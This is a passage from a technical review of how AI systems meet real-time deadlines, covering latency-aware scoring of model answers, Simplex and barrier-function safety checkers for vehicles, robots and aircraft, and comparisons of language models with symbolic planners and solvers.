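Even a response within a second can come too late. In one Snake game, a model chose a safe turn but took 824 milliseconds to respond, while the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. The snake had moved one square further by then, so the turn sent it into a deadly object. Speed alone wasn't enough either, since no model's average score exceeded 16.62 when the games kept running during its response.

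Pan and colleagues then used GPT-6.1-sol to write instructions for Jev between games, with a method they call TORSI. GPT-6.1-sol studies recordings of Jev's failed games, returns to saved moments with the game paused or slowed, tries other moves, and drafts instructions. Jev tests the draft at normal speed, and GPT-6.1-sol revises it. The new instructions replace the old ones only if they raise Jev's average score on a separate set of tasks. For Snake, one lesson was to keep an escape route open instead of following food into a dead end.

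After two rounds, Jev's average on unseen tasks rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. The teaching cost about $24 in model fees, and Jev made no calls to GPT-6.1-sol while playing. Practice seems to have mattered, since one round of instructions based only on recordings left the average at 13.08, while a round that also included practice by both models raised it to 19.35. However, Pan and colleagues did not give each version the same amount of practice.

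The instructions also helped other models. The average for StartLux 4B, another decision model, rose from 12.22 to 25.05, though most of that gain came from a single game, where its score rose from 2 to 65. The larger StartLux 27B improved overall but got worse at two games. These tests used the same six types of game, so they don't show whether the instructions would work in unfamiliar situations, such as an emergency that nobody had practised for.

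Models that answer in one pass also have weaknesses that matter under deadlines. According to *System Switch* (2026), independent benchmarks show that they struggle with arithmetic and with inferences that take several steps. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jev could pick out records without error from up to 20,000 tokens of text, but its accuracy fell to between 53% and 80% when the answer depended on 16 updates to one user's record. When given an outdated summary of the situation, Jev followed it, and its confidence score did not reveal the error.

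Symbolic modules can help with speed indirectly. If code keeps the record up to date and does the arithmetic, a dispatcher can use a fast model for a decision that would otherwise need a slow one. RealtimeBench already does some of this with ordinary code, which turns the game into a description, calculates some distances and timings, and lists the legal moves. All the models compared had this help, so the benchmark doesn't show how much it contributed.

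In *System-One RSI*, Fu, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave code a larger role. Their fast model looks at the screen of an action game and answers questions such as whether an attack is coming. An explicit decision tree, which reasoning models wrote beforehand, then chooses the action. Each decision takes about 230 milliseconds. In *Zenless Zone Zero*, the system won two of five fights before the researchers trained the model to recognise attack warnings, and all five afterwards. The decision tree and the response time stayed essentially the same, so the improvement probably came from the training, though five fights are too few to be sure.

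Running several copies of a model at staggered times can produce more frequent decisions without making the model faster. If three copies each take 240 milliseconds and start 80 milliseconds apart, a new decision can arrive every 80 milliseconds. Each decision still uses input that is 240 milliseconds old, and the method fails if the copies have to queue for the same server.

### What a late answer is worth

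Evaluations often report a model's accuracy and speed separately, which can mislead because the late answers may be the best ones. Barazandeh and colleagues measured the size of the resulting error in their laboratory tests.

Let $v$ be the value of an answer compared with the fallback action, and let $T$ be 1 if the answer arrives in time and 0 if it is late. A late answer delivers nothing, because the fallback runs in its place. If every answer is valid, the average value delivered is

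$$\mathbb{E}[T v],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all decisions. Multiplying the share of answers that arrive in time by their average value gives $\mathbb{E}[T]\,\mathbb{E}[v]$ instead. The two are equal only if late and punctual answers are worth the same on average, or if all or none of the answers are late.

In their example, half the answers arrive in time and the average answer is worth 0.2 more than the fallback. Multiplying the averages predicts $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. But suppose that the punctual answers are worth 0.05 and the late ones 0.35, because the model takes longest on the cases where it helps most. The system then delivers only $0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.025$, a quarter of the prediction. In general, the overestimate is

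$$\bar t\,(1-\bar t)\,(\bar v_{\text{late}} - \bar v_{\text{on time}}),$$

where $\bar t$ is the share that arrive in time and each $\bar v$ is an average value. Here it comes to $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.075$, which is the gap between 0.1 and 0.025.

Barazandeh and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,200 simulated decisions about whether to accept or reject a sample, with rejection as the fallback. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, 45% of Claude Haiku 5.5's answers in thinking mode arrived in time. Those answers were worth 0.051 on average, while the late ones would have been worth 0.251. Multiplying the share of answers that arrived in time by the average value of all answers predicted 0.073 per decision, but the system delivered 0.023. The same calculation within groups of similar decisions predicted 0.047, still about twice the value delivered.

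Of the thinking-mode answers that met the deadline, 96% contained no reasoning tokens, because the deadline removed nearly every answer that involved reasoning. Fast mode, which never reasons first, delivered about 0.048, more than twice as much as thinking mode. In a repeat with 300 new decisions, multiplying the averages again overstated the value of thinking. This time thinking mode delivered slightly more than fast mode, but the difference could be due to chance. The error in the usual calculation is therefore better established than the ranking of the two modes.

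The result also depends on what the system does by default when an answer is late. The researchers rescored the answers as if late ones led to accepting the sample, and found that the usual calculation understated the advantage of thinking at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds. A dispatch centre that sends the nearest crew by default would get different results from one that sends nobody.

*Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (2026) proposes essentially the same measure, which counts an answer's quality only if the answer arrives by the deadline. It also warns against crediting a system for saying "Let me think" after a tenth of a second when the real answer comes ten seconds later.

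With this measure, the best model depends on the deadline. In a separate test of four models, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.454 when late answers counted, but only 0.047 with a deadline of 2.1 seconds. Claude Sonnet 5.5 in fast mode had the highest score at that deadline, 0.284. At deadlines of 4 seconds or longer, a faster version of Opus at twice the price scored highest.

### Delays outside the model

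A model can also miss a deadline because its server is busy. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor and sent it either 8 or 56 requests at once, with a 45-second deadline. In thinking mode, the share of answers that were valid and on time fell from 79.2% with 8 requests to 1.4% with 56.

The server's total output tripled, so it would have looked more productive on a standard throughput measure. But each answer came out at about half the speed, and the average time to finish rose from 39 to 87 seconds. An answer of $n$ tokens meets a deadline of $s$ seconds only if roughly

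$$n \leq r\,(s - t_0),$$

where $r$ is the speed in tokens per second and $t_0$ is when the first token appears. With 8 requests this allowed about 1,500 tokens, and with 56 it allowed about 600, while half of the thinking answers needed more than 1,260. Fast-mode answers were only seven tokens long and all arrived in time under both loads.

A dispatch centre is likely to face this problem during a major incident, when many people use the system at once. Its engineers should test response times at that load and could reserve capacity for urgent requests.

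Delays can also occur before the model receives the request. After a measurement became available, preparing and spacing out the requests took a median of 4.6 seconds. If the 2.1-second deadline starts at that same moment, this delay alone made at least 96.5% of answers late, in both fast and thinking modes.

A system can reduce the damage by requesting a fast answer and a reasoned one at the same time, and using the reasoned one only if it arrives before the deadline. On recorded answers, this delivered slightly more value than the better single mode but cost 1.78 times as much as thinking mode alone. A live test was inconclusive.

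### Which remedies are symbolic

Most of these methods use some ordinary code, even if only to start a model or stop a timer. The table separates that code from what makes the answer arrive in time.

| Remedy | Why the answer arrives in time | Symbolic part |
|---|---|---|
| AgileThinker | Scheduling: two models run at once | Only the code that runs them |
| Real-time reasoning training | Training | None |
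| Jev | Model design: one pass and no written answer | None |
| TORSI | Slow reasoning happens before the game | Written rules, which a neural model still has to apply |
| System-One RSI | Model design, with slow reasoning done in advance | A decision tree that chooses the action |
| Requesting two answers | Scheduling | Only the rule that picks one |
| Exact calculation | Code replaces the model | All of it |

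The last row refers to the laboratory tests, in which the simulated sample had 42 possible hidden states. A short program could use the measurements to calculate how likely each state was, then choose the action with the highest expected value. No language model could do better, and Barazandeh and colleagues don't suggest using one where such a program exists. The program was optimal because they had defined the process themselves. In a real laboratory, someone would first have to build an accurate model of the process.

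In one Gym test, DeepSeek-R1 had to write code during the game, and the code then chose the moves. Code can choose a move almost instantly, but the game continues while the model writes it. With 32,000 tokens per step, this method scored 0.94 in Freeway, where a simple search finds the best route, but 0.21 in Snake, where the code looked only a few moves ahead. With 4,000 tokens per step, the scores fell to 0.35 and 0.02.

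Engineers can avoid this delay for the spill by writing the code beforehand. A language model may still help read an unclear alert or judge how dangerous the chemical is. Its response time matters only for those tasks, and the system can send a suitable crew by default if the model takes too long.

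## Robots, vehicles and aircraft: fast controllers with a checked fallback

A dispatcher can wait a few seconds for an answer, but some machines need a new command every few milliseconds. A language model is far too slow for that. Small neural networks are fast enough, and they now do some of the quick control that engineers used to program by hand. A common safeguard is a simple checker that switches to a trusted fallback while the machine can still recover, and aviation has a standard for this. The robotaxi company Waymo also has a checking layer in its cars, though we can't tell from its safety record how much that layer contributes.

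### Why an average latency proves nothing

Suppose a controller has to issue a command every millisecond. It takes 0.2 milliseconds in 999 of every 1,000 cycles and 50 milliseconds in the other. The average is about 0.25 milliseconds, a quarter of the limit, yet roughly once a second the machine goes 50 milliseconds without a new command, in which time a car at 20 metres per second travels a metre.

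Engineers therefore need the worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take on its hardware with any permitted input. They can calculate an upper bound from the program and the hardware, or add a margin to the slowest of many test runs. Testing is easier but may underestimate the worst case.

A small control network is easier to run on a fixed schedule than a language model, because it typically does the same amount of arithmetic for every input, while a language model may write 300 tokens or 20,000. *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026) measured how much the timing of such networks varies at 1,000 cycles a second. With one software package, the slowest cycle took at most 29 microseconds longer than the median when the program had real-time priority, which makes the operating system run it ahead of others.

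Without that priority, one of the networks missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines when four other processes competed for the same processor core. Turning on real-time priority fixed the problem. Another network took 89 microseconds per cycle at 1,000 cycles a second but 228 at 400 cycles a second, because the core slows down when it is mostly idle. Testing only at the higher rate would have understated the time at the lower rate by more than half.

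Graphics processors make worst-case running times harder to establish. *RTGPU* (Gheibi-Fetrat, Ahmadi-Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) lists the causes, which include jobs that the processor can't interrupt for something more urgent. According to *DARIS* (2025), methods that predict the worst case for neural networks often either reduce throughput or give overly pessimistic estimates. A pessimistic bound is safe, but if a network never takes more than 2 milliseconds and the analysis can only guarantee 10, engineers have to buy faster hardware or run the controller less often.

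Symbolic modules can be unpredictable too if, like Agent-C, they rely on a general solver instead of a simple comparison.

### The Simplex design

The Simplex design combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple one that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains the design with the example of a car driving towards a wall. The car must not hit the wall, but checking only that rule would be useless, because a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour still satisfies it.

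The checker has to test whether the car can still stop. Suppose the brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. From speed $v$ it needs $v^2/16$ metres to stop, so with $s$ metres left it can recover as long as

$$h = 16s - v^2 \geq 0.$$

Every tenth of a second, the main controller proposes an action, such as holding the current speed. The checker calculates what the car's position and speed would be a tenth of a second into that action. If $h$ would still be at least zero, the car carries out the action. Otherwise the backup controller brakes as hard as it can.

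At 20 metres per second, the car covers 2 metres per step. When it is 28 metres from the wall, the next step would take it to 26 metres, where $h = 416 - 400 = 16$, so the checker lets it continue. At 26 metres, the next step would take it to 24 metres, where $h = -16$, so the backup brakes. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so it ends up one metre from the wall.

This guarantee holds whether the main controller is a neural network, a tired driver or a buggy program. The car starts in a state from which it can stop, and the checker permits only actions that lead to another such state, so braking always remains an option. The same switch can also brake if no proposal has arrived by the time the car reaches the last point from which it can stop safely.

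The guarantee holds only if the numbers in the checker are correct. If a wet road halves the braking power, the car needs 50 metres to stop, and a checker that waits until 26 metres to brake will let it crash. An error in the measured distance or speed could have the same effect.

For complicated machines, engineers often can't find a formula for the recoverable states. The checker can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and see whether it ends safely. The simulation uses computing time in every cycle, and it may become less accurate further into the future. But Hobbs and colleagues point out that this approach removes the need to verify the backup controller. If the backup fails to find a new safe manoeuvre, the machine carries out the last one that passed the check. Even the backup can therefore be a neural network, provided the checker is correct.

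The US Air Force has used a system of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the main controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Its designers worried almost as much about false alarms as about crashes. One pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Based on tests of when pilots felt they had to pull up, the designers decided that the system should step in only with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. A half-second delay in the software would use up a third of that margin.

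### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A Simplex checker does nothing until the last moment and then brakes at full force. If it returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the two controllers may take over from each other again and again, which engineers call chattering. A control barrier function instead limits how fast the margin $h$ may shrink:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha\, h(x).$$

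Here $x$ is the state of the machine, and the positive number $\alpha$ sets how quickly the margin $h$ may shrink. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, so $h$ never drops below zero.

For the car, let $u$ be its acceleration, with negative values for braking. Then $dh/dt = -16v - 2vu$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, a speed of 20 and 30 metres left, $h$ is 80 and the condition becomes

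$$-320 - 40u \geq -80, \quad\text{so}\quad u \leq -6.$$

The car has to brake at 6 metres per second squared or harder. The table gives the limit at other distances for a car still travelling at 20 metres per second.

| Distance to the wall | Margin $h$ | What the condition allows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 400 | Speeding up by at most 2 m/s² |
| 45 m | 320 | Holding speed or slowing down |
| 35 m | 160 | Braking at 4 m/s² or more |
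| 30 m | 80 | Braking at 6 m/s² or more |
| 25 m | 0 | Full braking only |

The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the main controller's output. A car under this filter would start to slow at 45 metres, whereas the Simplex checker would not intervene until 26 metres. A higher $\alpha$ would make the filter act later and more sharply.

A barrier filter with one control and one limit needs only a single comparison, but a robot with dozens of joints and limits has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats this extra computation as a drawback of barrier functions and favours Simplex for machines with limited computing power. It also lists chattering as a problem with barrier filters, whereas Hobbs and colleagues say the filters avoid it. This disagreement may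 reflect a difference between theory and practice, since a real computer applies the barrier condition in steps instead of continuously.

Both kinds of checker are symbolic modules, because they apply fixed rules to explicit numbers. Unlike a temporal-logic monitor, they have a model of how the machine moves, so they can test whether a rule can still be kept. The spill rule can be checked the same way, with the minutes to spare, $h = 20 - \tau - d$, as the margin. If the AI model hadn't sent the crew by the time $h$ reached zero, a Simplex checker would send them.

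### What the aviation standard requires

In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it happens about once in a billion flight hours or less. One aircraft would have to fly for more than 114,000 years to log a billion hours, so engineers can't confirm such a low rate through test flights alone. Run-time assurance, the general name for safeguards like Simplex, lets them focus on proving that the checker and the fallback work.

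ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets requirements for such safeguards. It was written with unmanned aircraft in mind, for functions such as machine learning that have not gone through aviation's usual design checks. Each safeguard needs a monitor, a switch, at least one recovery function, and an input manager that checks incoming data before the other parts use it.

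The designer has to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. At 20 metres per second, the car would travel 4 metres during a 0.2-second delay in its sensors and software, so the checker would have to act 4 metres sooner. The recovery function's output must also be ready when the monitor selects it.

Designers must also work out the system's coverage, meaning the situations in which a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. They may use the system only in those situations. ASTM also recommends setting an acceptable rate of false alarms, and warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed main function.

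The standard requires evidence that these parts are reliable, but they don't have to be symbolic. Such evidence is much easier to produce for a short formula than for a neural network. The standard also allows a person to serve as the recovery function.

*Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) describes a more neural approach from international guidance on functional safety, in which several different networks perform the same prediction task and then vote. This protects against errors that only one network makes, but the networks may all fail on the same inputs. Waiting for enough of them to finish before voting also adds to the timing problem.

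### Robots that run at several speeds

Figure's *Helix* describes a control system for humanoid robots that combines two kinds of model. Models that understand images and language are general but slow, while networks that turn camera images into movements are fast but narrow. According to Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, the slow model in the 2025 version had about 7 billion parameters and updated its goals 7 to 9 times a second, while the fast one had 80 million parameters and controlled the upper body 200 times a second.

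The slow model sends the fast one a new goal 8 times a second, as a list of numbers. The fast network makes about 25 decisions for each goal, so the robot doesn't have to stop and wait for the slow model. Running quick and slow language models in parallel works on the same principle, but the robot's fast network has only 5 milliseconds per decision. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Implementation* describes a similar division in Nvidia's GR00T N1.5.

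Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* adds a third, faster network for balance and coordination. It has 10 million parameters, issues commands 1,000 times a second and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Figure therefore replaced a symbolic module with a neural one in the part of the robot with the tightest time limit.

A robot with this system unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a continuous four-minute run. The run shows that a neural network can keep a robot balanced at this speed, but not how reliably. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rate or number of attempts, and that the dishes were plastic.

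Figure's announcement describes no separate safety checker. One would be harder to design for a walking robot than for a car, because a car can brake to a standstill but a robot that freezes mid-step may fall over. However, the fallback wouldn't have to finish the robot's task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that a safe controller only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again. For a humanoid doing the dishes, that might mean putting down the plate and crouching.

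### Driving systems in 2026

Waymo's cars also use separate fast and slow components. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a fast component that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Another component uses the output of both to plan the car's path, and a separate onboard layer then checks that path.

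Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the checking layer "AI-based". The layer tests each path against physical limits and traffic laws, but unlike a plain Simplex checker, it also uses techniques from reinforcement learning and generative AI. The description does not specify how much of the layer consists of fixed rules, so Waymo is better evidence for independent checking than for symbolic checking.

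Tesla emphasises a single network. In a post that Teslarati reported, its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, said that training adjusts the whole network at once, from the sensor inputs to the driving controls. Waymo also trains its model this way, "end to end", although people often present the two companies' approaches as opposites. The difference is that Waymo's model also produces explicit lists of objects and road features, which the separate layer can use for its checks. End-to-end training doesn't rule out a checker, and Elluswamy's account doesn't establish whether Tesla's cars have one.

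In Tesla's supervised system, FSD, the recovery function is the driver, who needs enough warning to take over. In March 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a deeper investigation into whether FSD can detect that poor visibility has impaired it and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026). The investigation covers nine incidents, one of them fatal, according to Electrek. A separate NHTSA inquiry, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers cars that, among other things, drove through red lights.

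A checking layer might have helped in some of these cases, but only if it had accurate information. A rule against crossing on red is easy to program, but a checker that gets the colour of the light from the same faulty network will approve the crossing. In fog, a checker that relies on the same cameras may miss the same car. The aviation standard includes an input manager for this reason, and Waymo's lidar and radar could help a checker where cameras fail.

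Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a driver can't be the fallback. A small number of Cybercabs entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), but it concerns how Tesla certified the vehicle under federal safety standards, so it may reveal little about how the car checks its own decisions.

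### What crash records can and cannot show

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95% fewer than the 58 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

IIHS's independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, also found an advantage for Waymo, though a smaller one and on a broader measure. It counted crashes serious enough to report to the police over about 50 million driverless miles, and the rate was 68% below that of human drivers. The rate was 4% higher in Austin, but the cars drove only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. The study excluded freeways.

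These figures are good evidence that the whole system is safer than human drivers on the roads where it operates. They can't show how much the checking layer contributes, because Waymo also has detailed maps, a limited service area and more kinds of sensors than a camera-only car. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky because even the best models hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). That is a reasonable argument for a checker, but Waymo has a commercial interest in the answer.

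Comparing Waymo with Tesla doesn't solve this problem. FSD's record reflects the software and the supervising driver together, and crash statistics omit software mistakes that the driver corrects in time. The regulator's files list incidents without the mileage needed to calculate a rate, and opening an investigation doesn't establish that there is a defect.

Even a direct trial on the road would take a very long time. If removing the layer doubled the rate of serious crashes, Waymo would expect about 6 in 271 million miles instead of 3, a difference that chance could easily produce. Testing in a simulator is more practical. Waymo could run the same driving model through the same dangerous scenes with the layer on and off, and count how many crashes the layer prevents and how often it brakes unnecessarily.

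## When hybrid systems outperform neural ones, and when they do not

Switching Waymo's checking layer on and off in a simulator would be a fair test because nothing else would change. Comparisons between hybrid and purely neural systems rarely change only one thing. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares models that write plans directly with a small Llama model that describes the problem for a separate planning program. The Llama model also had extra training for the task, so the planning program may not explain the whole difference in results.

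The better comparisons suggest that a symbolic module helps most when a problem needs a long search and its facts are easy to write down formally. It helps little, and can do harm, when the problem is short or the text leaves much unstated. As models have improved, this advantage has shrunk but not disappeared.

### Planning without a planner

In a planning task, a system gets a starting situation, a goal and a set of possible actions, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Language models used to be bad at this. In 2023, GPT-4 produced workable plans for about 12% of standard test tasks. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, a 2024 test of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, called progress up to then surprisingly slow.

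Results had changed by the time Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp published *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2026). They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight task types from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. The block-stacking tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. An older benchmark for language models went up to only 5 blocks and 16 steps.

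The language models and three planning programs received the tasks in PDDL, a formal language for specifying the objects, the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires and changes. The planning programs had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The language models had one attempt per task, without tools, and the provider's default limit on output length. A program called VAL checked the models' plans, and any valid plan counted, however long.

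The table compares Scorpion Maidu, the best of the planners, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the language models. The last column shows results with every name in the task replaced by a random string.

| Type of task (45 of each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Making sandwiches for children with allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
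| Painting floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Running a lift | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Coordinating planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Pushing boxes | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Collecting and using spanners | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Delivering packages | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total (360) | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini leads by 11 tasks out of 360, with one attempt at each, so the result is better evidence that the two are level than that Gemini is ahead. The trend across GPT models is clearer, with GPT-3.5 solving none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 20 and GPT-5 205.

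Scrambling the names does not affect a planner, which never uses their meaning. With scrambled names, Gemini solved 14 fewer tasks, while GPT-5's total fell from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1's from 157 to 93. Gemini's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the task types despite the scrambling, so memory may have helped it there. But on the four types it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total, which suggests that it can plan from formal rules alone. The unscrambled scores are more relevant to the spill because a dispatcher's crews and trucks have meaningful names.

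The planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved a task within seconds. Gemini sometimes used all of its 65,536 reasoning tokens, which would take about 22 minutes at 50 tokens a second. That is within the planners' 30-minute limit but far too slow for a crew that has to leave by minute 8.

The study also compares a model with a planner, not with a hybrid. The tasks were already in PDDL, so they did not have to be translated from English, a step where hybrid systems often fail. None involved durations or deadlines. Corrêa and colleagues add that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible. This fits the results of Mantenoglou and colleagues, who asked for shortest plans and saw o3's success on block-stacking fall to zero as the number of constraints grew.

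The two methods are good at different tasks, so combining them would help. A system that ran both and kept any valid plan would have solved at least 279 tasks, 34 more than Gemini alone, counting only the better of the two scores for each type of task. It would need a checker such as VAL, because a language model that fails may still return a plausible but invalid plan, whereas a planner that fails usually runs out of time.

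### Logic puzzles with and without a solver

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compared two uses of the same model. GPT-4o either reasoned in text or wrote a program stating the facts and constraints for a symbolic tool to solve.

Some of the problems were zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in each house in a row and what each person likes, given clues such as "the person who likes red lives next to the person who likes yellow". Four houses with four features each allow $24^4 = 331{,}776$ arrangements, and six houses with six features allow about $10^{17}$. A solver can go back and try another value when it reaches a conflict, but GPT-4o tended to reason forwards from the clues.

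The other problems in the table are school-level arithmetic. In the reversed version, the model is given the answer and has to find a missing number in the question. In the hard version, the numbers are much larger.

| Problem | Reasoning in text | Python program | Python program, after one worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed arithmetic | 90.3% | 87.6% | 87.5% |
| Arithmetic with large numbers | 69.1% | 75.7% | 72.6% |
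| Easy zebra puzzles | 77.9% | 69.7% | 96.4% |
| Hard zebra puzzles | 8.9% | 26.5% | 62.1% |

The solver made the greatest difference on the hard puzzles, but more than half of that gain came with the worked example, which showed GPT-4o how to turn each sentence into a line of code. The scores for reasoning in text came from a public leaderboard and were obtained without a worked example, so the last column overstates the solver's advantage. Even so, CodeLlama 13B, a much weaker model, solved 20% of the hard puzzles with a solver and an example, more than twice GPT-4o's score when reasoning in text.

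On the ordinary version of the arithmetic problems, GPT-4o scored 94.6% when it reasoned in text and 87.7% when it used Python. The gap was much wider on EntailmentBank, a set of questions that require combining everyday scientific facts. GPT-4o scored 81.8% there in text, but 27.4% when it wrote a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, without being shown an example. Questions like these leave out facts that readers take for granted. A dispatcher who reads that crew 2 is at a warehouse fire knows that crew 2 is not free, but a solver can use that fact only if the model writes it down as a rule.

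On short problems, models newer than GPT-4o (2024) gain almost nothing from a solver. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's reasoning model on three standard logic benchmarks. Adding a solver changed each model's average score by between −0.25 and +0.63 percentage points. Earlier studies with GPT-4 and GPT-4o had reported gains of 5 to 19 points on two of the same benchmarks, although those systems could also retry or vote among several answers.

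The two benchmarks that count reasoning steps stop at five, so Wang and colleagues generated longer problems. Solver-aided models led models that reasoned in text by about 5 points at 6 to 9 steps, 8 points at 10 to 13 and 14 points at 14 to 17. On the longest problems, the solver-aided models kept 76.7% of the accuracy they had on problems with one or two steps, while the models that reasoned in text kept 62.2%.

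A solver's logic is as sound at step 17 as at step 1, so the hybrid system's decline on longer problems comes from translation. A longer problem has more terms for the model to define and reuse consistently. If it labels a crew "free" in one formula and "available" in another, the solver treats them as unrelated. The real gap between the methods may be somewhat larger than the measured one, because Wang and colleagues, when preparing the problems, discarded any on which a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's. This probably removed some that were hard to solve in text.

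With a solver, open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters came close to GPT-5 on the standard benchmarks. Most models with 1 to 4 billion often failed to write valid logic. But the benchmark sentences are simple and easy to translate. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) tested five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on 204 questions with more varied sentences. All five were more accurate when they reasoned in text than when they translated for a solver. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 70.6% in text and 58.3% with the solver. Asking the models to reason before they translated narrowed the gap for every model but did not close it.

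The solver did make the models less sensitive to wording. A smaller test of 81 questions replaced key nouns with implausible ones without changing the logic. Scores with the solver changed by less than 5 points, while Llama's score when reasoning in text, without the solver, fell from 92.6% to 72.8%. Even on the altered questions, though, Llama was less accurate with the solver, scoring 55.6%.

### Questions about time

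The tests with GPT-4o and its successors had little to do with dates, but *Unreasonable Effectiveness of LLM Reasoning* (Panas, Payani and Belle, 2025) makes a similar comparison for questions about time. In an earlier method, a language model extracts a timeline of events from a text and then answers questions from it. Panas, Payani and Belle replaced the question-answering step with fixed rules based on Allen's interval algebra. They expected the answers to improve, but they didn't.

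Both versions seemed close to the limit set by the first step, because neither could reliably answer questions about events that were missing from the timeline or had the wrong date. But the language model did make mistakes in the second step. It also got other questions right without sound reasoning, which offset some of those mistakes.

Suppose the timeline contains the facts needed to answer 80 of 100 questions. Code that follows the rules gets those 80 right. A model might get 4 of them wrong but guess 4 of the other 20 correctly, and so also score 80. A dispatcher would prefer the code because it can flag the 20 questions for which it lacks facts. Similarly, in the tribunal cases, the hybrid was far more accurate than the model alone on the cases the hybrid answered, but slightly less accurate when abstentions counted as errors.

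Another approach is to give the model a symbolic notation and let it do the reasoning itself. In Liang, Zeng and colleagues' *NeSTR* (2025), a prompt asks the model to rewrite each fact in a fixed form, draw conclusions, check them for consistency, revise them if necessary and then answer. For example, the model might write

$$\text{works\_for}(\text{Pelikan},\ \text{Valparaiso University},\ 1946,\ 1949).$$

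The same network draws the conclusions and checks them, without an outside program. This method raised GPT-4o-mini's average on four sets of questions from 49.7% to 85.2%. Without the symbolic notation but with the other steps, the model still scored 80.1%, so most of the gain came from working through the problem in stages and about 5 points came from the symbols.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues then moved the reasoning into code, which makes *STAIR* (2026) the closest thing to a like-for-like test on questions about time. Code selects the answer from the list of dated facts whenever it can. For example, to find Pelikan's employer before Concordia Seminary, where he started in 1949, it picks the job with the latest end date on or before that start date. If the code can't interpret a question, a language model restates it in a fixed form without answering it. The model answers directly only if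 that also fails.

The table shows the average share of answers that matched exactly.

| Model | NeSTR: the model reasons | STAIR: code reasons where it can |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.1% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.8% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 84.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.2% | 91.5% |

The weakest model gained the most from STAIR. Exact-match scoring favours STAIR somewhat, because its code copies the answer word for word from the text. On a measure that gives partial credit, the gain was 12.7 points for Qwen2.5 7B but only 2.8 for GPT-4o-mini. None of these models was near the frontier in 2026.

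STAIR probably succeeded where the rules of Panas and colleagues did not because its facts were easier to extract. Many of its source texts already resemble a table, giving each fact as a simple statement with a start and end date. On the set of questions that suited it best, the code answered 91% without calling a model, and the average time per question fell from 3.90 to 0.31 seconds. On the hardest set, it answered only 28% without a model, and the average time rose from 3.13 to 3.61 seconds.

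### The mathematics olympiad

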